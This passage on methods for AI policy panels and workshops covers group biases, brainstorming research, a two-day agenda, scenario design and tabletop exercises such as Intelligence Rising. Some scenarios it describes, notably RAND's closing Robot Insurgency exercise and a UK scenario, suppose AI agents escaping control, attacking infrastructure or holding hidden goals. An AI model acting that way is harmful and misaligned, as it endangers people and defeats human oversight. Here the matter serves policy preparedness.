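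Test questions can also be about existing facts that the experts can't look up. For the hospital panel, an insurer or a security firm could supply unpublished figures from past incidents, such as the share of intrusions in which attackers reached the backups, or the median number of days before surgery resumed. A laboratory or testing institute could supply benchmark results it is about to release. Organisers could collect a dozen such questions in a few weeks.

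When test scores set the weights on a mixed team, the choice of test questions largely decides whose judgements count most. Machine-learning researchers will probably do best on questions about benchmarks, and the hospital administrator on questions about backups. A test made up mostly of benchmark questions would therefore give the researchers the most weight across the whole forecast, including the parts they know least about. It would be better to score people separately on each kind of question and use each set of weights only for the matching parts of the problem.

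Ten questions are also too few to separate good experts from fairly bad ones. Someone whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time will miss no more than two out of ten in 38 percent of tests, and so will often look well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person will miss three or more in 7 percent of tests. It therefore seems wiser to use the results as feedback, telling panellists before they start on the real questions how often their ranges missed, and to publish the performance-weighted figure beside the equally weighted one.

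None of these questions resembles a catastrophe in 2040, but an analyst forecasting one can at least find out which estimates matter. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input to see whether the result changes, because an error in an input that hardly affects the result does little harm. They also point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same countermeasures in the same order. A minister choosing between better hospital backups and limits on AI access may need only the ranking.

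## Running the discussion and generating proposals

The panel can begin its discussion once members have submitted their first private estimates. A mixed team should be most useful at this stage, because an engineer can tell an economist something that changes the economist's forecast. In experiments this happens less often than organisers hope, but the experiments also show fairly clearly what prevents it, and most of the obstacles are easy to fix.

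### What goes wrong when experts talk

In conversation, people mostly repeat what everyone already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students read profiles of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best, and had to choose one. When every member read the full profiles, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, everyone read the best candidate's bad points, but each member saw only a few of the good ones. Between them, these groups had all the facts, yet only 18 percent chose the best candidate. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups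 in which everyone had all of it.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If n people know a fact and each has a probability p of mentioning it, then

chance that it comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, is 30 percent, a fact that all four members know has a 76 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30 percent chance. In a panel of twenty, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a fact that only the former weapons inspector knows still has a 30 percent chance.

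Unlike Stasser and Titus's students, members of a mixed panel have reason to suspect that their colleagues have read different things, which probably helps. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser and two colleagues found that groups discussed more of the unshared information when everyone knew who was the expert on what. A facilitator can check whether such information is coming up by asking panellists in advance for a few relevant facts that others may not know, and ticking these off as they are mentioned. If most are still unticked after an hour, the panel is discussing what its members already knew in common.

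Deference to status also makes people hold back. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes a 1969 experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told members of some groups that all their colleagues had experience with group brainstorming. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and groups that heard nothing about experience produced the most. People who thought they were among experts said they felt more inhibited, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that they may also have thought nobody needed their ideas. Both reactions seem likely on a panel that includes a laboratory director and a Nobel laureate.

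Confidence can have the same effect as rank. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people factual questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing someone else's answer and how sure that person was. In simulations based on these revisions, one very confident person could draw a whole group towards their answer, unless enough of the others already agreed on a different one. If a panel's second estimates move towards one person's first estimate and the written reasons contain nothing new, the panellists are probably deferring to that person.

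The first number mentioned pulls later estimates towards it, even if it is uninformative. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. In a meeting, the anchor may be the first speaker's probability or a forecast printed in the briefing. A facilitator who has private estimates from before the meeting can spot anchoring by checking whether later estimates cluster more closely around the first number spoken than the private ones did.

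### When answers narrow without improving

Even without a dominant speaker, seeing other people's answers can make a panel look better informed than it is. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and his colleagues put 144 students into groups of twelve and had them answer each of several factual questions about Switzerland five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing the others' answers made estimates more alike without making the group's combined estimate more accurate. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers, and the students became more confident.

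All this can happen at once. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 30. They then see that their average is 50, and each moves halfway towards it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10, 20, 30, 40, 150 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 100 |
| Group average | 50 | 50 |
| Average squared error of the members | 3,000 | 1,050 |
| Squared error of the group average | 400 | 400 |

The members' average squared error falls by almost two-thirds, so they could reasonably feel that they have learned something. But the group's error hasn't changed, because the first answers also averaged 50. The truth was in the middle of the estimates and is now at the bottom, so a reader who treats the range as a measure of uncertainty will think values below 30 are much less likely than before.

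The average stays at 50 only because everyone moves by the same proportion. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and found that they moved by different proportions. When each person saw the average answer of four others, the group's average became more accurate over the rounds, because people who started close to the truth revised less than people who started far away. In other groups, everyone was linked to one central person, and the result depended on how good that person's estimate was.

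Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to find out why studies of social influence disagree. They concluded that the effect depends on both how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the first estimates are distributed. Suppose the five people in the table move halfway towards one randomly chosen member instead of the average. If the true value is 30, the group's average gets closer to it in four cases out of five, and gets worse only if they follow the person who said 150. If the true value is 60, the average gets worse whomever they follow. A panel forecasting AI can't know which of these situations it is in, so it can't tell whether letting one person lead will make its average better or worse.

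Exchanging reasons seems to help more than exchanging numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone, then talked in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of first answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes in its review of this research that one minute of discussion per question was enough. It also cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that social influence made people's answers more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases.

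These results are encouraging, but they come from questions with known answers, where someone in a group of five may remember the height of a similar building. Panelists can't recall facts about 2040 in this way. Still, the results are a good reason to split a panel of twenty into several small groups that talk separately, because the groups can't copy one another's mistakes and a facilitator can compare their answers.

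### Why brainstorming aloud produces fewer ideas

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists have tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal groups", which are the same number of people working alone, whose ideas are pooled with duplicates counted once. Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

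There were three popular explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. People in groups might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe tested all three. In one experiment, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Boys who expected the researchers to assess them individually did better than boys who expected only a joint assessment, so some had been leaving the work to others. But even with individual assessment, groups of four produced 32 ideas on average, while four boys working alone produced 84. The researchers rated 3 of the groups' ideas as good, compared with 13 from the boys working alone.

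Fear of criticism also reduced the number of ideas. University students working alone on ideas for economic growth produced 46 on average, but only 24 if they expected fellow students to watch a recording, and 29 if they thought judges were listening. Livestreaming a strategy workshop could have a similar effect. However, when Diehl and Stroebe added the same pressure to both group and individual sessions, most of the gap between them remained.

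One experiment tested the effect of waiting to speak by putting students in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed who was speaking. Some students could speak only when nobody else was, as in a polite meeting, while others could ignore the lights. In each 15-minute session, the students were asked for ways to reduce unemployment.

| Working conditions for four people | Different ideas |
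|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106.0 |

Taking turns more than halved the number of ideas, even when students heard nothing that could distract them. The groups also had enough time, since talk filled only 73 percent of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which stops them from developing new ones. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference is large and later research supports it. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the earlier studies and found that brainstorming groups produced fewer and worse ideas, especially when the groups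 were large. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a 2014 review, still names waiting for a turn as the main cause of the loss.

If twenty people share an hour-long session equally, each can speak for three minutes and has to wait for the other 57. In a review from the 1990s, Stroebe and Diehl attribute brainstorming's continued popularity to an "illusion of group effectivity". They found that even the best remedies for waiting only brought groups up to the level of people working alone. A workshop therefore has little reason to use its shared time for generating first ideas.

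### Working alone first and together second

A government looking for an AI policy needs a few very good proposals much more than a long list. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, therefore looked at the top of the list. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

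best = μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) rises slowly with the number of ideas, from 1.63 for 12 ideas to 2.01 for 28. A group can improve its best idea by having better ideas on average, more of them, or more varied ones. It then has to recognise the best idea.

Girotra and colleagues recruited 44 students from a product design course and had them invent products for students, such as sports equipment. Every student worked in groups of four using two methods. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. At the end, each group agreed on its five best ideas. At least 20 business students rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10, without knowing which method had produced it.

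| | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

Groups whose members started alone produced more than twice as many ideas, and their best ideas were clearly better. But they lost this advantage when they chose among their ideas. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, and both kinds of group chose ideas that scored about the same as their average idea, so picking five at random would have done about as well. In a second set of ratings, from students asked whether they would buy the products, the choices of groups that had started alone scored higher (4.95 against 4.63), but still no better than those groups' average idea. The rankings that students gave their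 own ideas before the group met predicted the outside ratings better than either kind of group ranking did.

Girotra and colleagues found that groups that worked together throughout built on previous ideas more, but that this did not lead to better ideas or more of them. To measure this building, they had judges code how closely each idea resembled the one before it. The result is evidence against the claim, often made by supporters of brainstorming, that people in a group improve one another's ideas.

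In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, however, Girotra says that finding the very best idea takes a pure brainstorming group, because its results vary more. A larger spread in quality could in principle make up for having fewer ideas. By the formula, a group with 12 ideas would need a spread about 23 percent larger to match the best of 28 ideas of the same average quality. But the 2010 experiment found no significant difference in spread, and it compared the averages of each group's top few ideas, not the single best one. An organiser should probably go with the published results.

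It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI policy. A student can judge a new gym bag fairly well, but hardly anyone can rate a treaty on inspecting data centres without help from a lawyer and a chip engineer. Developing such a proposal takes several people's knowledge, even if one person thought of it. It is therefore sensible for participants in a strategy workshop to come up with ideas alone, develop them in groups, and be cautious about the ideas the group likes best.

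### The nominal group technique

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven turned a similar division of work into a meeting format, the nominal group technique, in 1971. Participants sit together but first write down their ideas in silence. The facilitator then takes one idea from each person in turn and writes it on a board, going round the table until nobody has any left. The group briefly discusses each item to clarify it. Finally, everyone privately picks and ranks a few items, usually five, and the facilitator adds up the points from these rankings.

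In the nominal group technique, people still take turns speaking, but only after writing down their ideas, so waiting hinders them much less. Van de Ven and Delbecq compared it with Delphi and ordinary discussion in 1974, using 60 groups of seven. Nominal and Delphi groups produced more ideas than the discussion groups, and members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied.

The vote is the weaker part because the totals can hide a split. Suppose seven people each give five points to their first choice, four to their second and so on. If all seven put a reporting scheme for AI accidents third, it gets 21 points. If four people put a ban on large training runs first and the other three leave it off their lists because they find it unacceptable, it gets 20. The totals are nearly equal, but the group is split only over the ban. A report that gives only the totals leaves out this split, which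 is what a minister would most want to know about.

### A two-day agenda for twenty people

The agenda below applies these findings to a workshop on what two governments should do about dangerous AI training runs. The evidence supports the order of the steps, but the durations are practical guesses. Two weeks before the workshop, each participant sends in private forecasts and three relevant facts that they think the others won't know.

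| Time | What participants do | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1**, 9:00 | Briefing: hear the exact question, the collected facts and who knows what | Corrects misunderstandings; keeps forecasts and favoured policies out of the presentation |
| 9:45 | Private writing: put each proposal on a separate card, then rank their own | Enforces silence; asks for at least five cards each |
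| 10:45 | Sharing: hear two cards from each person and read the rest on the wall | Reads cards aloud without names; allows only clarifying questions; merges cards only if both writers agree |
| 13:15 | Private selection: choose five proposals to develop | Takes the six most popular, plus two that few people chose but whose writers ranked them first |
| 13:45 | Mixed small groups: four groups of five develop two proposals each | Separates managers from their staff; has each person begin with what only they know |
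| 16:30 | Private objections: write the best objection to another group's draft | Passes the objections to the next day's critics |
| **Day 2**, 9:00 | Assigned critics: two people attack each proposal, for 15 minutes per proposal | Stops the proposal's supporters from replying until the critics finish; records every objection |
| 11:15 | Revision: groups change their drafts | Checks that each draft answers or concedes every objection |
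| 13:30 | Private scoring: rate each proposal | Collects scores without names and shows how they are spread |
| 14:15 | Discussion of the widest splits, then a second private score | Asks for the reasons behind high and low scores; doesn't press for agreement |
| 15:15 | Minority reports: dissenters write up their case | Helps dissenters put it clearly; doesn't let the majority edit it |
| 16:15 | Check of the record | Reads back the proposals, scores and unanswered objections |

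The small groups get the most time because people can develop ideas in them without waiting long to speak. In 165 minutes, each member of a group of five has about 33 minutes to speak, compared with about eight in a meeting of all twenty. Each group should have a machine-learning researcher and someone who has worked in government. The sponsor needs an assistant to run each of the four groups, and the lead facilitator can move between them.

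Reserving two places for unpopular proposals wastes some effort if the proposals are bad, but Girotra and colleagues' groups chose so poorly that a workshop shouldn't rely on one quick vote. Writers' own rankings also seem to contain useful information. Drawing at random from the remaining cards would be another easy safeguard.

The best critics of a proposal are people who doubt it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. The facilitator can find genuine dissenters by reading the private objections written on the first day. If nobody objects to a proposal, the facilitator still has to assign someone to argue against it. For a proposal that other governments or companies might evade, a role-play may be a better test.

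Participants should give each proposal separate scores for how much it would reduce the risk, whether governments could adopt it, and how hard it would be to evade. With a single score, a participant who thinks a ban would work but never pass might give it the same 5 out of 10 as one who thinks it would pass but never work. The report should show all twenty participants' scores, because an average can hide the fact that half of them think a proposal is nearly worthless. Ten scores of 9 and ten of 1 average to 5, the same as twenty scores of 5.

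A minority report can be a single page. It should state what the dissenters dispute, what evidence would change their minds, and how many people from each profession support it. It should appear beside the proposal, because few readers will look for it in an appendix. A single dissenter is enough to justify a report, since that person may be the only participant with relevant experience, such as having inspected a weapons site.

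The facilitator can strongly influence the result. Merging two cards can remove an idea, and ending a discussion can protect a weak argument from scrutiny. The facilitator shouldn't have a stake in the outcome or be the most eminent person in the room, although organisers often choose that person out of politeness. The facilitator also needs to know enough about AI to notice when two people use "training run" differently. One solution is to have an experienced outsider run the meeting while a technical assistant listens for confusion, with neither offering an opinion on the proposals.

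### Two gatherings that set research priorities

Two recent efforts to list research priorities for AI safety used quite different methods from this agenda and from each other. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), more than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and officials from several governments' AI safety institutes. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had prepared a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen earlier lists of priorities. The draft went to all participants and was revised several times in response to their written and spoken comments.

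The final document aimed to present points of broad consensus and left out AI policy. Starting from a draft was practical, because a hundred people sharing an eight-hour day have less than five minutes each to speak. This approach also suits a document that needs the support of rival companies and countries. But the draft was a strong anchor. Although participants could add or change items, no one can tell what they would have proposed without it.

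The organisers repeated the exercise on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries and a committee of 14. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse a separate area of research, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its conclusion reports a high level of agreement on priorities but also notes that contributors disagree about how to rank the research objectives. It doesn't identify which ones they would rank differently. This is a serious gap in a list of priorities. Contributors can easily agree that better tests of AI systems and better incident reporting are both worthwhile, but a funder who can afford only one needs to know which ranks higher.

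The workshop for Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper was much smaller, with 22 specialists, and aimed more to find open questions than to reach agreement. The researchers collected questions from literature reviews and the workshop discussion, then sorted them under five headings: the structure of risk models, their scope, the evidence that goes into them, how to test and update them, and who should govern them. They later narrowed these to a list of research areas and six recommendations. Although the workshop participants supplied much of the material, the researchers decided what to keep. Some of the researchers had also helped create the two modelling methods that the paper compares, which may have influenced which questions seemed important.

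Jackson and colleagues recorded disagreement better than the Singapore documents did. For example, they report that participants disagreed about how often to update a risk model, although most thought that new evidence should trigger an update, not only a fixed schedule. Participants also disagreed about how detailed models should be, and some wanted AI developers to build the basic models and outside evaluators to challenge them. But the paper includes no votes or list of participants, so a reader can't tell how many people "some participants" refers to, or whether the cybersecurity specialists disagreed with the governance specialists or with one another.

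In a workshop discussion that is also relevant to Singapore, participants liked the idea of an AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. They also noted that the panel's need for consensus exposes it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. A consensus among AI developers and governments could be too mild for the same reason, because participants can get a strong statement weakened by objecting to it but usually can't get a stronger one added.

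The organisers of both gatherings could have fixed much of this by asking each participant, after the last revision, to divide 100 points privately among the research areas, and then publishing the results by profession and, in Singapore, by country. This would have taken about ten minutes per person and wouldn't have required anyone to reopen the text.

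## Testing proposals with scenarios and role-play

A proposal that withstands a panel's criticism may still work only in the future its writers had in mind. A retraining programme helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, and a ban on large training runs achieves little if AI progress stalls anyway. Scenario workshops test proposals against several different futures, while tabletop exercises test how other players might react to them.

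### How a scenario workshop is built

Organisers start with critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but are hard to predict. Even a few of them combine into too many futures to discuss. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the UK's Government Office for Science dealt with this in 2023, when it wrote its first AI scenarios with help from over 70 experts. Its staff chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or contradictory. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

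The new set, published in June 2026, adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because how widely companies use AI is a different question from how many workers it replaces. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, so the published scenarios cover only five of the 15,625 possible combinations. AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in the last, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and has hidden goals. None includes action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy and ask what it would change.

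The pairs are useful because they hold the technology roughly constant. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. Defences generally keep up with attackers in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and criminals use them widely. A policy that relies on a few companies guarding their models could therefore work in Slow Burn and fail in Open Frontier, even though AI is no more capable there.

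A workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 used more extreme futures. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe combining five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one) into 30 futures, and keeping five. In three of those, someone has built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030.

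Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. Two of the three superintelligence scenarios assume that people can control the system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this highly unlikely, but they included those scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome. Those are good reasons for choosing what to discuss, but the choice also made it likely that the workshop would mainly recommend that governments start preparing for such systems now.

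Once the futures are ready, each small group takes one and works out what it would mean for the group's own field. A health official might ask what hospitals would need if free AI models helped criminals attack them, and what the ministry would wish it had done three years earlier. The groups then exchange proposals and check how well each would work in the other futures. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applies this check to twenty policy options across five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

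One way to do the check is to score each proposal in each future and calculate its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available proposal:

regret = best score of any proposal in that future − this proposal's score

The scores below, out of 10, are invented for illustration.

| Proposal | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
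| Retraining for displaced workers | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4.7 | 8 |
| Ban on very large training runs | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Compulsory reporting of AI accidents | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 4 |

Accident reporting does best on both measures. But if the organisers include three versions of the take-off future, as the Ottawa workshop had three kinds of superintelligence, the ban's average rises to 6.4 and reporting's falls to 5.2. The ban then comes first on average, although nobody has learned anything new about the future. The largest regret doesn't change, so it is the safer measure when organisers have picked futures because they are interesting rather than likely. However, a single far-fetched future can decide which policy does best on that measure. Both measures can also favour a mild policy that never scores very badly, even though a score of 5 in the take-off future might still mean disaster.

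### Threshold 2030

Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, shows how much a scenario workshop can produce and how far its stories can differ from its forecasts. Metaculus and the AI research group Convergence Analysis organised it, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The 30 participants were economists, AI policy experts and forecasters, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD and the United Nations.

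The organisers supplied three versions of AI in 2030 and asked participants to set aside their own expectations about AI's capabilities. In the first version, AI is an improved 2024 chatbot that still acts only when instructed. In the second, it outperforms people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks but struggles to combine them or to deal with people. In the third, it outperforms people at all mental work and can replace nearly any employee.

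On the first day, participants wrote alone about how each version would affect the economy and society. The experiments on brainstorming suggest this is the right way to begin. They produced over 100 pages. For the first version, they mostly described modest unemployment and falling pay in creative jobs. For the third, their projections of unemployment went as high as 40 percent, with governments paying everyone a basic income. Some imagined AI systems writing most political programmes and gaining limited legal status, like that of a company. Others wrote about people losing their sense of purpose along with their jobs.

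On the second day, participants formed five groups and drew causal diagrams, one each for productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. Each diagram linked measurable indicators to causes that are harder to observe, and those causes to an economic result. For instance, the typical length of a clinical trial in 2030 would indicate how strictly governments regulate AI in drug testing, which affects productivity. The groups also predicted some of these measurements, assuming that the third version of AI had arrived. This step is worth copying because it turns a scenario into a list of early signs to watch for.

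Metaculus separately asked participants what they actually expected, and their forecasts were much less dramatic than the stories. By 2030 they expected 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians, a 2 percent increase in global unemployment, and hardly any change in the share of national income that goes to workers.

The stories and the forecasts don't contradict each other, because the stories assumed a level of AI that participants may have thought unlikely. Suppose someone expects unemployment of 40 percent with the third version of AI and 5 percent otherwise, and forecasts 7 percent overall. If the 7 percent is an average over both possibilities, this person gives the third version a probability of about 6 percent:

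(7 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 0.057

A facilitator can do this calculation on the spot and ask whether 6 percent sounds right. If the person says it should be 30 percent, either the story or the forecast needs to change. Some participants may have gone back to existing trends when asked for a number. Another explanation, from the organisers, is that participants expected companies to adopt even very capable AI slowly.

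The main debate was also about the share of income going to workers. One group argued that it could rise by 2030, because AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive in the meantime. The other argued that AI was already replacing people in call centres, content creation and transport, and that this would speed up. Most participants ended up expecting little change by 2030 but were much less sure about later years.

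The conference was less useful as a test of proposals, because there were few to test. Participants wrote more than eighty questions for future forecasts, but the organisers found a "glaring lack" of research on specific economic policies for AI. Describing three scenarios in detail doesn't by itself produce a policy, so an organiser who wants to test proposals should collect them first.

### Adding forecasts and history

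In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to connect policies, scenarios and probabilities more directly in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how suddenly AI advances and on whether companies and countries cooperate or compete. Specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and suggested government policies and agreements between companies that could affect the top twenty or so. The organisers turned these into forecasting questions. Teams of technical and policy experts, each with at least one experienced forecaster, then answered them.

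This is a sensible design, but it had too few people for the number of questions. About 20 took part, and the average question received only 5 or 6 forecasts. For example, the median chance of more than ten developers working at the frontier in 2030 was 51 or 68 percent, depending on policy towards AI hardware. Suppose the six forecasts behind the median of 51 percent were 30, 40, 45, 57, 75 and 80. If the person who said 45 had said 80, the median would have been 66 percent. One person can therefore produce nearly the whole apparent effect of a policy. Metaculus itself rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate. It would have been better to ask everyone only the five most important questions.

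One group at AI Pathways wrote a story in which the world agrees to a lasting pause. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and public outrage leads the United States to propose a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 computing operations. China, which in the story is at least five years behind and has not managed to train a model as good as GPT-4, signs in return for access to advanced chips, which by then contain tracking and remote shut-off. However, the Government Office for Science notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that cost a fraction of what Western competitors had spent, and that the United States lost its uncontested lead. The story was not meant as a forecast, but writing it showed that the treaty depended on China being far behind. Anyone who proposes the treaty now needs a stronger reason for China to sign.

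Historians can help people imagine futures that are very unlike the present. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which studies economic history, tested this at a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the workshop used backcasting, in which participants start from a desirable future and work out how the world could have got there. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. Half worked on a future in which everyone votes directly on public decisions through an AI tool, and half on one in which AI-enhanced and ordinary people live in harmony. They imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how their future came about, and a technology journalist interviewed them about their books.

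Both groups spent much of the morning disputing the futures they had been given. Over lunch they heard three case studies about earlier technologies, covering job losses, investment bubbles and monopolies. Their afternoon discussions were broader. One group asked how institutions from the twentieth century would have to change, and the other asked how governments with so little technical expertise could regulate fast-moving companies.

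Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but the change could also have come from participants having had a whole morning to raise their objections. They recommend that later workshops measure the benefit formally. One simple way is to give one group the case studies before the morning session and the other group the same material at lunch. Lempert and colleagues also suggest letting participants write the futures themselves, which would probably have reduced the morning's arguments.

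### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a scenario workshop, some participants usually have a reason to try to defeat the proposal. The designers write an opening situation and assign roles, each with its own goals and resources. Play proceeds in turns, each representing a period such as a week or two years. In each turn the teams decide what to do, often secretly and simultaneously, and an umpire rules on what happens. The umpire may use judgement, dice or a table of each side's strengths. Large games have several umpires, known collectively as a "white cell". The organisers can also introduce events such as an election or an accident. In the debriefing afterwards, participants step out of their roles and discuss what they did and why.

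To test a ban on large training runs, the organisers could introduce a report that inspectors have found an unregistered data centre, and see whether the players representing the two governments enforce the agreement, renegotiate it or ignore the report. The debriefing matters because players often do things that they would never recommend. Someone playing a company may secretly break a treaty, then explain in the debriefing which clause made this easy.

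In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) distinguish tabletop exercises from decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants respond to a situation and explain their choices, but those choices don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. Longer games give more detail, but organisers can repeat short ones with many different groups, which is useful because the outcome depends so much on who is playing.

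### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on their own game, Intelligence Rising, which they ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people played in teams representing the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Teams divide their research effort between branches of AI and describe a few policy actions in their own words, such as restricting chip exports or stealing a rival's research. Dice decide American elections, with adjustments for how the country is doing. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

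Near the end of almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked on AI safety or were training to do so. Teams did sometimes agree to pause earlier in the game, and those games often turned out better. This suggests that an agreement to slow down should take effect well before anyone is close to winning, when the leader has less to lose by waiting.

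Theft of AI models was also among the most common events, and teams often discovered late in the game that a rival had copied their work. In about a third of the more recent games, China's dependence on computer chips led it to invade Taiwan. Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. In particular, the country that was behind needed a credible promise that it would stay independent. Without one, it had a reason to attack before the leader's system was ready.

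These findings come from three facilitators who had also helped design the game and who wrote the paper with a fourth colleague, Alexander Saeri. Each facilitator first listed their main lessons alone, and Saeri then led a session in which they grouped the lessons. This is a reasonable way to collect impressions, but the facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the paper's claims about what "usually" or "frequently" happened rest largely on memory. The three had also been comparing notes for years, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

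Gruetzemacher and colleagues built some of the game's findings into its rules. One of the main lessons was that companies move faster than governments can regulate them, but they explain that they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, to show players how quickly things could change. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate, but its effects on stability in the game are not a discovery, because the designers chose the pace.

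The finding about delays is more convincing because players had a free choice, though the rules may also have influenced what they chose. Each team had conditions for winning and the game ended after an afternoon, so a player who waited might lose. A real company can wait six months and still release its system later. Facilitators could test whether the rules mattered by running some games without winners and checking whether any team decides to wait.

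### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises put participants in one room, on the same side, during a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, made up of the most senior security officials, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

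In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it, and the participants have to advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

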